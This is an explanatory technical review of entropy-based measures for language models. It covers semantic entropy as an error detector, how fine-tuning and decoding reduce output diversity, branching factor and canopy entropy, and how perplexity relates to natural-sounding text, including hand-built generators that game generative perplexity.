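Semantic entropy was more stable than most other methods when a language model marked the answers instead of word overlap, but its score for Mistral on NQ-Open still fell from 0.836 to 0.729. The language model is the better marker, since its chance-corrected agreement with three people who checked 200 answers was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for word overlap. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two markers disagreed, so word overlap would do better on ordinary answers.

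Length partly explains these results. Wrong answers tend to be longer, and word overlap penalises long answers even when they are right, so any detector that responds to length looks better than it is. Semantic entropy correlates with length, at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. When the prompt included five worked examples, the average length of the sampled answers scored 0.721 and 0.713, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy.

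Marking and clustering can also share errors. Li, Dai and Li used a DeBERTa entailment model to mark answers that didn't match the reference exactly, and entailment models also do the clustering. Odd phrasing can cause these models to mark a correct answer wrong and also split the samples into extra clusters. This counts as a success in the test, although the method has detected only the phrasing.

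Other studies use different rules for marking answers. Ciosek and colleagues count an answer as right if its F1 score, another measure of word overlap, passes 0.5. When a model declines to answer, Janiak and colleagues count that as an error, while Li, Fang and colleagues leave the question out. A model that always replies "I don't know" has a semantic entropy near zero, so counting those replies as errors lowers the score of semantic entropy, and leaving the questions out avoids this.

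Even with the same model, question set and marker, the results can point in opposite directions. Two of the tests had Llama-3.1-8B answer TriviaQA questions and GPT-4o-mini mark the answers:

| Test | Sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janiak and colleagues | 10 | 0.832 | 0.789 |
| Li, Fang and colleagues | 5 | 0.709 | 0.910 |

The remaining differences are in the prompts, the selection of questions, the treatment of refusals, the number of samples, the entailment model and the weighting. Software errors can also matter. Ciosek and colleagues found that Farquhar and colleagues' code occasionally put identical answers in different clusters because the entailment model failed to match a string with itself. No published test varies these factors one at a time, so their individual effects are unknown.

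Changing the marker shifted semantic entropy's score by roughly 0.11 at most on a single question set. Going from TriviaQA to all 17 datasets in the benchmark lowered it by roughly 0.11 to 0.17. Unexplained differences between the two tests of Llama-3.1-8B come to about 0.12. Together, these effects are large enough to account for the gap between 0.58 and 0.79, even if models make arbitrary errors equally often.

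The favourable results come mostly from factual questions with short answers, where entailment works best and there is usually one right answer. The evidence is much weaker for long reasoning, code and yes-no questions. The most capable model in any of these tests is GPT-4o. Newer models have long overtaken it, and their mix of arbitrary and consistent errors may be different.

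## How training and decoding change the two entropies

Developers first train a language model to continue text from a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. They usually then train it further, which changes its probabilities and so both entropies. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference training trains it to favour the kinds of answers that people or other models rated higher. Two common methods are DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and PPO, which uses a reward score. Some models are also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems. Decoding, the procedure that draws text from the probabilities, can change both entropies without further training.

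### What further training removes

Further training generally makes a model's answers to a prompt more similar in meaning. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) examined 50 answers to each of eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food", and found the tuned model's topics far more concentrated than the base model's.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. It samples 16 answers per prompt and measures the average embedding distance between them. That distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for a version trained to reason before answering (Think), and 0.11 for one trained to answer directly (Instruct). The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each training stage removed or restored.

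| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The training data probably matters as much as the method. Think learned from the answers of only two other models, while Instruct's training data came from more varied sources. Instruct regained some of the lost diversity even though it started from the fine-tuned Think model.

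Some of the drop in diversity comes from wrong answers disappearing, which is an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about format. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that further training increases semantic diversity among outputs of sufficient quality. Tuned models produce more such outputs, which more than offsets the greater repetition among those from preference-trained models. The two results are compatible because the first study measured how much answers differ, while the second measured how many different good answers a user gets.

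The loss of variety in meaning can grow with model size. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". They used a language model to label each story's location, genre and six other attributes, then averaged the entropies of the labels. Entropy increased with size in the base models but decreased with size in the tuned models, probably because larger models fit the fine-tuning examples more closely, and those examples cover a narrower range of meanings.

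Springer and colleagues' remedy is to sample meaning and wording in separate steps. During pretraining, the model learns to write a short description of a text's content before the text itself. Fine-tuning then trains the model only on the text that follows the description, so it keeps its original range of descriptions. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the tuned and base models.

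The evidence on wording is less consistent. Karouzos and colleagues call the collapse "semantic, not lexical" because a length-corrected count of distinct n-grams stayed level or rose. On story prompts, the count rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. But repetition within a story also lowers the count, so a base model that gets stuck repeating a phrase would score low even if its stories had little in common.

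Other results depend on the task and the training data. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* found that preference training made code less varied in words and structure but made creative writing more varied in both. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), a model trained on summaries of Reddit posts wrote summaries of news articles. PPO lowered its syntactic diversity score from 0.86 to 0.63 and its semantic diversity score from 0.46 to 0.21. When the model had also received supervised fine-tuning on news summaries, preference training changed almost nothing.

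Answers can also differ less from one another because each one covers more. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) compares studies of output diversity, including one in which tuned models combined several viewpoints in a single longer answer. These diversity scores don't hold meaning fixed, so they don't measure lexicographic entropy.

### The branching factor

Token probabilities give a more direct measure of how far training narrows a model's choices. The branching factor is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave as much uncertainty per step as the model's real choices do. For answers of N tokens it is

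BF = exp( H(S | x) / N )

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimate the branching factor from 50 sampled answers per prompt. For long answers, they exponentiate the average surprisal per token, so the branching factor is close to the typical perplexity of a model's own output.

Tuned models usually had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. The difference was largest at the start of an answer, where tuning could lower it from 12 to 1.2. In one series of models writing stories, supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, however, DPO lowered it more than supervised fine-tuning did, by 26% compared with 15%.

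Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning mainly teaches a model to open with words that set a style, such as "Sure", and that even the base model has few likely continuations after such an opening. To test this, they had a base model write answers but used a small tuned model to supply single words wherever the base model was uncertain. The branching factor fell, though some of the drop may have come from replacing the base model's most uncertain choices.

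The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models. Replacing the preceding text with random tokens raises it again, so the decline seems to come from the model continuing its own text.

A lower branching factor can mean less variety in meaning, wording or both, but it doesn't show which. If it falls from 4 to 2 in 20-token answers, the string entropy falls from 27.7 to 13.9 nats in all three cases. Longer answers can offset this fall, since 40-token answers with a branching factor of 2 also have a string entropy of 27.7 nats.

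### Canopy Entropy

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, propose a measure that includes length. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at each token, and add up the entropy along each path:

CE* = average of Σ_t H(next token | x, s₁, …, s_(t−1))

The sum runs up to and including the choice to stop, and the average covers all prompts and answers. They prove that, averaged over prompts,

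CE* = H(N | x) + H(S | N, x)

The first term is the uncertainty about the length N, and the second is the uncertainty about the content once the length is known. The two terms sum to the ordinary string entropy H(S | x) because a complete string determines its length.

In the example where a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, "Paris" and "London" have the same length. The answer is therefore short with probability 0.6 and long with 0.4, so the entropy of its length is 0.67 nats. The choice between the two short answers adds 0.27, for the same total of 0.94 nats. Splitting that total into meaning and wording gives 0.33 for meaning and 0.62 for wording.

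Cheng and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three models on maths, coding, sentence completion and stories, with 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The branching factor fell in all twelve comparisons, by 6% to 82%. Canopy Entropy fell in every comparison outside story writing, where the results were mixed:

| Model, writing stories | Branching factor, base | Branching factor, tuned | Canopy Entropy, base | Canopy Entropy, tuned |
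|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 2.11 | 445 | 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.24 | 3.07 | 1,320 | 471 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.68 | 2.16 | 692 | 892 |

Gemma's increase came from longer stories. The published figures imply that their average length grew from about 330 to 1,120 tokens, which more than offset the narrower choice of token at each step.

The semantic share of each total depends on which outputs count as having the same meaning. If stories with the same plot outline count as equivalent, even a million equally likely outlines would account for only 13.8 nats. Nearly all of the string entropy would then be lexicographic, and Gemma's lexicographic entropy would have risen after tuning.

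Cheng and colleagues also tested how closely token-level uncertainty tracks semantic diversity, which they measured as embedding distance. Their regression controlled for length, task, prompt and model family. When entropy per token rose by one standard deviation, the log-odds of the distance rose by 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for tuned ones. A distance of 0.2 would rise to 0.33 for a base model and 0.65 for a tuned one.

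Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuned models convert uncertainty into varied meaning more efficiently than base models. This is consistent with the overall loss of variety, because a model can have less uncertainty while a larger share of it concerns meaning. But tuned models have much lower entropy per token, so the slopes for tuned and base models come largely from different entropy ranges. If embedding distance levels off at high entropy, base models would have a flatter slope for that reason alone. Cheng and colleagues present their results as descriptive rather than causal.

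### Grammar and vocabulary in news text

Two studies compare the grammar of model-written and human news using the English Resource Grammar, a detailed computer grammar of English. It assigns each phrase to a construction, such as a subject followed by a verb phrase, and each word to a lexical type, a class of words that behave alike grammatically. For example, "law" has one type in "the law" and another in "there is a law that dogs must wear collars", where it takes a clause that states what the law is.

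Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, compared opening paragraphs from the New York Times with versions that six base models from 2023 wrote when given the headline and the first three words. The table shows the entropy, in nats, of the constructions and lexical types in each collection of texts.

| Writer | Constructions | Lexical types |
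|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 3.342 | 4.727 |
| Falcon 7B | 3.221 | 4.700 |
| The other five models | up to 3.284 | above 4.727, up to 4.877 |

The models were less varied than journalists in constructions, but all except Falcon were more varied in lexical types, meaning that they spread their words more evenly over grammatical classes. The models still used fewer different words than the journalists did. In samples of 25,000 sentences, between 5,300 and 6,200 dictionary entries appeared only in the human text, compared with 2,000 to 2,700 that appeared only in a given model's text.

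Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, using articles from 2025 and six newer tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The new models' text was less varied than both the journalists' and the older models' text, in constructions and especially in lexical types. The human text had hardly changed. Of the new models' sentences, 1% to 4% had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 32% of the journalists'.

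Gude and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as the cause, but the newer models also differed in size, training data and prompt. The older models continued a text, while the newer ones were told to write one paragraph of several sentences. Comparing base and tuned versions of the same models would be a better test.

Guo and colleagues made such a comparison and found that tuned models used more varied words in stories. This doesn't contradict the news results, because their study counted n-grams rather than grammatical classes. In all three studies, each model wrote one text per prompt, so the results show how much a model's writing varies across prompts, not how much its answers to one prompt vary.

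*Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) reports that essays by 18 models have 0.57 to 0.62 bits of entropy per word, less than written English (0.72) or spoken English (1.26). These figures are weak evidence. The method estimates how predictable each symbol is from up to six earlier ones and extrapolates to longer contexts, but even with millions of words, most long contexts are too rare for a reliable estimate. At a temperature of 1.5, the method gave negative entropies, which are impossible. The paper also discusses sample size in terms of an alphabet of about 45 characters, so it is unclear whether the unit is a word. The essays all answered similar prompts, while the human texts came from many genres.

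### Temperature and other decoding choices

Raising the temperature increases the entropy of each token choice, but it doesn't always increase semantic entropy. Suppose a model answers with one token, which is "telephone" with probability 0.4, or "computer" or "PC" with probability 0.3 each. "Computer" and "PC" mean the same thing here, so the two possible meanings have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the temperature moves the three token probabilities toward 1/3 each, so the probabilities of the two meanings move toward 1/3 and 2/3, and semantic entropy falls.

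| Temperature | "Telephone" | "Computer" or "PC" | String entropy | Semantic entropy | Lexicographic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 raises the semantic entropy slightly, because it shifts probability from a meaning that has two wordings to the most likely string. At even lower temperatures, "telephone" gets most of the probability and all three entropies fall.

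Semantic entropy usually rises with temperature, but the range of meanings may change less than the text does. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) varied temperature and top-p, a setting that drops the least likely tokens. Some settings gave more diverse continuations, but the average embedding for a given prompt stayed in a similar region.

Tuned models can be less sensitive to decoding settings because they have fewer likely next tokens. Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped excluding unlikely tokens. On science and maths questions, the accuracy of the base Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the tuned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The contrast was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter models, where even the tuned version lost a fifth of its accuracy.

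*Intent Factored Generation* controls meaning and wording separately. The model first generates a short statement of the answer's intended meaning at a high temperature, then writes the answer at a lower temperature to keep the text coherent.

Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, tested chain-of-thought decoding, which generates a continuation from each of the model's ten most likely first tokens. The table compares it with ordinary sampling from Llama 3.1 8B.

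| Task | Predictive entropy, ordinary | Predictive entropy, forced starts | Semantic entropy, ordinary | Semantic entropy, forced starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Summaries | 0.39 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 1.63 |
| Code | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Foodeei and colleagues conclude that meanings can become more varied while the model becomes more confident about its tokens. However, the two columns can't be on the same scale, because semantic entropy can't exceed string entropy. Forcing ten different starts also makes the sample depart from the model's probabilities, so the higher semantic entropy describes the decoding method and not the model's uncertainty.

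The drop in predictive entropy may come from differences in the settings or software rather than from the forced starts. Foodeei and colleagues found a slightly larger drop on summaries, from 0.39 to 0.31, when they tested speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. In theory, this method speeds up generation without changing the probabilities, so differences in the settings or software could explain that drop too.

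### When varied meanings are useful

If a factual question has only one right answer, answers that differ in meaning can't all be right. With two equally likely meanings, at least half of the answers must be wrong. If a request has several good answers, the model's answers can vary without being wrong. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) therefore argues for measuring how much probability a model gives to adequate answers, however much those answers differ.

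In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) used semantic entropy to measure creativity. They gave models practical problems to solve with everyday objects, research ideas to develop and stories to complete. At each step, they sampled ten continuations, clustered them by meaning and calculated the semantic entropy. They continued from the model's most likely choice each time, then averaged the entropy over all steps.

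To check semantic entropy as a measure, three people compared the breadth of ideas from three models on 50 of the practical problems. Semantic entropy matched their majority judgment most closely, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for embedding similarity and 0.34 to 0.37 for measures of word overlap.

Semantic entropy correlated only weakly with how well the solutions met the task's requirements, as judged by a group of language models. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that semantic entropy measures exploration rather than error. But a weak correlation is unsurprising on the practical problems, where scores had little room to differ: every model's average was between 1.96 and 2.19 nats, close to the ten-sample maximum of 2.30. Strict entailment may also have separated continuations that shared an idea but differed in detail.

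The same ceiling may explain why two studies got different results for model size. Tan and colleagues measured the next step of a solution and found no clear change with size. Springer and colleagues compared broad features of whole stories and found that larger tuned models wrote less varied ones.

High semantic entropy is valuable only if the ideas are also good. Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, had one of the highest entropies on the practical problems, at 2.19 nats, but scored 0.00 for the effectiveness of its solutions. GPT-4o had a slightly lower entropy of 2.08 nats and scored 0.21 for effectiveness, the highest score of the 14 models.

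## Perplexity and what makes text look natural

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so obvious faults such as misspellings and scrambled word order usually raise perplexity. But lower perplexity does not always mean more natural text, because the most predictable strings are often dull, repetitive or empty.

"Natural" can mean grammatical, typical of human writers, or typical of a particular model. "Seven quiet Tuesdays ate the staircase" is grammatical, but people rarely write anything like it. If a model keeps repeating a phrase, its output may be typical of that model but not of any human writer.

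Surprisal is somewhat related to how acceptable a sentence sounds. *Thesis proposal* (2024) compares surprisal with reading times and people's acceptability ratings, and confirms the expected word-level link. It also tests whether people prefer sentences that spread surprisal evenly, and reports that the result depends heavily on the dataset, the language model and how the texts are filtered.

### The most probable string is rarely typical

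A standard illustration is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a surprisal of 51 nats. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a surprisal of 67 nats, which makes it about ten million times less likely. But there are about 10²⁸ such sequences, with a combined probability of 8%, while the probability of 100 heads is below 1 in 10²². The entropy of the 100 flips is 67 nats, and flipping the coin 100 times usually produces a sequence with a surprisal within 2 or 3 nats of that.

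A language model's most probable string is similarly unlike its usual ones. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used an exhaustive search to find the most probable output for each input, which was very often an empty string.

| Model | Task | Inputs whose most probable output is empty |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Translation from Chinese to English | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, trained further on short stories | Completing a story | 28.7% |
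| LLaMA-7B, base model | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca, tuned from LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco, tuned from LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 7.7% |

A good answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them. An empty answer has only one wording, so it can be more probable than any single good answer and still almost never appear in a sample. When base LLaMA's most probable output wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a request for a single fact.

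### The expected information hypothesis

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed an explanation for why quality first rises with probability and then falls. Under their expected information hypothesis, text that people perceive as human-like has a surprisal close to the entropy of natural language strings:

H − ε ≤ −ln p(s | x) ≤ H + ε

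Text above this range is hard to follow, and text below it conveys too little information. Nobody knows the true entropy of human language, so researchers use a well-trained model's entropy for the same prompt instead.

On this view, a perplexity means little without an expected value for the context. A 20-token sentence with 40 nats of surprisal has a perplexity of e^(40/20) = 7.4 wherever it appears. The sentence is ordinary as the opening of a story if 20-token openings average 40 nats, but odd as a reply to a request for the days of the week, where the average might be 10 nats.

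| Expected surprisal | Expected perplexity | Actual surprisal | Actual perplexity | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nats | 7.4 | 40 nats | 7.4 | Ordinary |
| 10 nats | 1.65 | 40 nats | 7.4 | Oddly surprising |
| 40 nats | 7.4 | 10 nats | 1.65 | Oddly predictable, perhaps a stock phrase |

How unusual a reply with a surprisal of 40 nats is depends on the spread of surprisal across replies as well as the average. If the average is 10 nats and the standard deviation is 5, the reply is six standard deviations above average. But a model that usually gives one stock reply and occasionally something unpredictable can also average 10 nats, and up to a quarter of its replies could then reach 40.

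To test the hypothesis, Meister and colleagues used GPT-2 to write stories and BART to summarise news articles. They generated text with several decoding methods, from beam search, which looks for highly probable strings, to plain sampling. For each task and method, five people rated each of 200 examples on a scale from 0 to 7. They rated the stories for fluency and naturalness. The researchers estimated the model's entropy for each prompt from 100 samples.

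They then took the human text and the three best-rated outputs for each prompt and counted how many had a surprisal within one standard deviation of the entropy. The share was significantly higher than for random samples from the model. Texts inside the range also had higher average ratings than texts outside it, and the worst-rated texts tended to have much lower surprisal. The pattern held after dividing surprisal by length.

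These results support only half of the hypothesis. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts had a surprisal above the range, because most of the decoding methods favour probable strings. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether people dislike text that is too surprising. It also can't separate the effect of low surprisal from the effects of other faults in the methods that produce it, such as repetition.

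### Locally typical sampling

A text can have the expected total surprisal by accident, if a baffling first half is followed by a very predictable second half. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, therefore apply the idea to each token. A string is locally typical if, at every step, the surprisal of the chosen token is within ε of the entropy of the next-token distribution at that point. Their sampling method works as follows:

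1. Calculate the entropy of the next-token distribution.
2. Rank the tokens by how close their surprisal is to that entropy.
3. Keep tokens from the top of the ranking until their total probability reaches a threshold τ.
4. Rescale the probabilities of these tokens to sum to one and draw from them.

Suppose five tokens have the probabilities in the table, which give an entropy of 1.33 nats.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Distance from the entropy | Rank |
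|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 3 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.28 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.56 | 2 |
| D | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.97 | 4 |
| E | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.66 | 5 |

With τ = 0.3, the method keeps B and C and excludes A, the most likely token. Top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches the threshold, would keep only A at 0.3. At 0.8, both methods keep A, B and C.

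As evidence for the idea, Meister and colleagues show that the surprisals of tokens in human text cluster around the model's entropy at each step. However, the centre of the cluster is weak evidence, because the average difference between surprisal and entropy is zero by definition for text sampled from the model. Whatever people prefer, the average should also be near zero for human text if the model's probabilities are accurate.

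Human raters scored stories from the different decoding methods almost equally. On a scale from 1 to 5, stories from locally typical sampling scored 4.13 or 4.15, depending on τ, stories from the other methods scored 4.09 to 4.13, and human stories scored 4.12, with standard errors of 0.02. Locally typical sampling had a clearer advantage in repetition, which stayed close to the human level for most values of τ, while other methods needed more careful tuning.

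The summarisation results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Beam search's summaries had the highest rating, 4.35, compared with 4.32 for locally typical sampling and 4.31 for human summaries, but these differences are within the margin of error. Under the summarisation model, beam search's summaries had a perplexity of 1.4 and the human ones 10.3. Text can evidently be far more predictable than human writing without readers rating it lower, at least when it is short and closely tied to a source.

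### What long samples have in common

In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) prove a related result about text that a model generates itself. For a text of N tokens, let l be the logarithm of its perplexity, and let h be the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew its tokens:

h = (1/N) × Σ_n H(next token | x, s₁, …, s_(n−1))

As N grows, the probability that l and h differ by more than any fixed amount approaches zero. This is a version of the asymptotic equipartition property, a theorem of information theory.

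Because entropy is average surprisal, the difference between the two at each step averages zero whatever came before, so positive and negative differences tend to cancel. The proof requires a lower limit on the nonzero token probabilities, but the tokens need not be independent and the text's statistics need not stay constant. If the standard deviation of surprisal is 1.5 nats at every step, the typical gap between l and h is 0.34 nats for 20 tokens and 0.05 for 1,000. In a single sentence, l can therefore be far from h by chance.

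The value of h depends on the text, because each token changes the distributions that follow. Two long samples from one model can therefore have different perplexities, each close to the h for that sample. The theorem applies to poor text as well as good text. Mudireddy and colleagues generated long texts with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and l stayed within two standard deviations of h in every case, including some of the longest texts, which were repetitive or ungrammatical.

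They then used Llama to score text from other sources. An article from *Harper's Magazine* had a log-perplexity several standard deviations above h, while excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several below it. The average token entropy for the *Alice* excerpt was only 0.08 nats, which shows that the model had memorised the passage.

| Text | Grammatical | Typical of human writers | Typical of Llama 3.1 8B |
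|---|---|---|---|
| *Harper's* article | Yes | Yes | No, too surprising |
| Excerpt from *The Great Gatsby* | Yes | Yes | No, too predictable |
| Long sample from Llama | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The method probably exaggerates the gap for the magazine article. To save computation, Mudireddy and colleagues calculated each entropy from the 100 most likely tokens, adding the actual next token when it wasn't among them. Human writers sometimes choose words outside the top 100. These words raise l a lot, but h leaves out most of the uncertainty about them.

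A model's typical texts are a tiny fraction of all grammatical ones. If the model's entropy is one bit per token lower than that of a uniform choice among all grammatical texts, at most about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ (1 in 10³⁰) grammatical texts of 100 tokens are typical of the model. Being atypical of a model is therefore not evidence of bad grammar.

Human writing shows a similar regularity, although the theorem doesn't apply to it. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* examined fiction and found that average surprisal per token varied a lot among short texts, but less as texts got longer.

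### The stable entropy hypothesis

A test that compares surprisal with entropy at each step can miss repetitive loops. When a model falls into a loop, the next token may have a probability of 0.99, so its surprisal and the entropy are both near zero and the text passes. Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) make this objection to local typicality in *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* and propose comparing the entropy with its usual level on human text instead.

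"The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding" measures the entropy of models' next-token distributions at every position in human text, smoothed by averaging over a few neighbouring positions. The average over many texts was nearly flat after the first few tokens. The paper defines a stable zone of 1.5 standard deviations on either side of this average, which contains about 87% of the smoothed values for human text. It hypothesizes that generated text reads better if the entropy mostly stays in this zone.

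With GPT-2 XL continuing Wikipedia paragraphs, beam search fell below the zone at 59% of steps and repeated itself heavily. In translation, where the source text restricts what can follow, it fell below the zone at only 8% to 10% of steps and produced good output. Across decoding settings, the share of steps outside the zone correlated at −0.92 with MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. The share below the zone correlated at 0.96 with repetition.

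These correlations compare decoding settings rather than individual texts, and they don't show that low entropy causes the bad text, because repetition itself lowers entropy by making the next token easy to predict. Arora and colleagues' own decoding method is a better test. It takes the most likely token while entropy stays in the zone, samples when entropy rises above it, and goes back to try a different token after several steps below it.

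| Decoding method | MAUVE | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 0.114 | 2.54 |
| Going back when entropy is low | 0.232 | 2.12 |
| Sampling when entropy is high | 0.652 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.688 | 0.70 |
| Beam search | 0.138 | 2.66 |
| Beam search without repeated three-token sequences | 0.476 | 0.67 |
| Locally typical sampling | 0.697 | 0.51 |
| Human text | 1.000 | 0.61 |

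Sampling at uncertain steps accounts for most of the improvement, and correcting low entropy directly adds little. Simply banning repeated sequences more than tripled beam search's MAUVE score, which suggests that repetition is much of the problem with high-probability text. In a small comparison, raters preferred the combined method to locally typical sampling 57% of the time.

### Probable text that reads well

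Yoshida and colleagues dispute that very probable text is bad because it contains too little information. They show that even a perfect model can have a bad most probable output if its training data contain a little repetitive noise. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad output becomes the most probable string once the fraction exceeds 8 in 10³⁰. If there are only 20 good outputs, as for a short translation, the fraction must exceed one third.

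If this explanation is right, excluding the noise should reveal probable text of good quality. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of an exact length, which rules out empty strings. For translations and stories, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant when the length allowed a complete sentence. But they tested lengths of only up to 12 tokens, which leaves little room for the loops that spoil longer texts. For longer outputs, they used an approximate search guided by a classifier and found text that was more probable than the output of ordinary beam search and that people rated higher.

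They also describe a case where typical text is worse than the most probable text. If every word in a 100-word story has a 10% chance of being misspelled, a typical story has about ten mistakes, and only about 3 in 100,000 stories have none. The most probable story has none, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Most readers would call that story better English than a typical one.

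Preference training separates probability from judged quality in another way. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the distribution that such training aims for:

q(s) = p(s) × exp( r(s) / β ) / Z

where p is the base model, r is a reward score that stands for human preferences, β controls how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and averaging over a large collection of texts sampled from q gives

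average surprisal under p ≈ average reward / β + constant

With β = 0.1, a collection of texts whose average reward is 0.5 higher would have about 5 nats more surprisal per text under the base model. Tan and colleagues found this trade-off between quality and probability in openly available tuned models. Quality here means the reward model's score, which may differ from readers' judgments.

### Gaming generative perplexity

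Some researchers still rank models, particularly diffusion language models, by the perplexity of their output. Diffusion models start from noise or blanks and refine all positions of a text over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. Researchers usually can't calculate the exact probability of their output, so they have a separate model, typically GPT-2 large, score a set of samples. The result is called generative perplexity.

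Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show why a low value can be misleading. For texts of L tokens from a generator G and a scoring model R,

L × ln(generative perplexity) = H(G) + KL(G ‖ R)

H(G) is the generator's string entropy. KL(G ‖ R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if G and R have the same probabilities and positive otherwise. A generator can lower its score by matching the scorer's probabilities more closely or by producing less varied text. The generator with the lowest possible score always outputs the scorer's most probable text, so its lexicographic and semantic entropy are both zero.

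Researchers try to catch such collapse by also reporting the entropy of the token frequencies within each text. That detects a text made of one repeated word, but not a generator that produces the same varied text every time. Franca and Tong built four generators that require no training to exploit this:

- Top-k draws every token independently from the k most common ones.
- Mirror draws half a text in the same way and then copies it.
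- Periodic lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency, over and over.
- Phrase bank strings together common five-token phrases at random.

The table compares them with human web text and some trained models. Plaid, CoBit-M and MDLM are diffusion models.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Entropy within each text | MAUVE | Coding divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 | |
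| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 | 0.456 |
| Periodic, k = 400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 | 3.972 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 | 0.080 |
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 | 0.113 |
| Mirror, k = 5,000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 | 0.479 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 | 0.884 |
| Top-k, k = 64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 | 4.783 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 | 0.117 |

The Periodic text repeats a 400-token list of commas, articles and prepositions, yet it scores better than Plaid. The texts have 1,024 tokens, so the scorer can predict everything after the first 400 by copying. If the copies added no surprisal, the first 400 tokens would average 7.6 nats each, a perplexity of about 2,000. Texts made from shorter lists had perplexities between 4.7 and 7.1, far below human text, and the entropy within each text was similar to that of trained models.

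The Periodic result is also a problem for the expected information hypothesis, at least as a practical test, because it shows that a text can have about as much surprisal as human text without being natural. Its log-perplexity is 2.98 nats per token, compared with 2.84 for human text and 3.56 for the left-to-right model.

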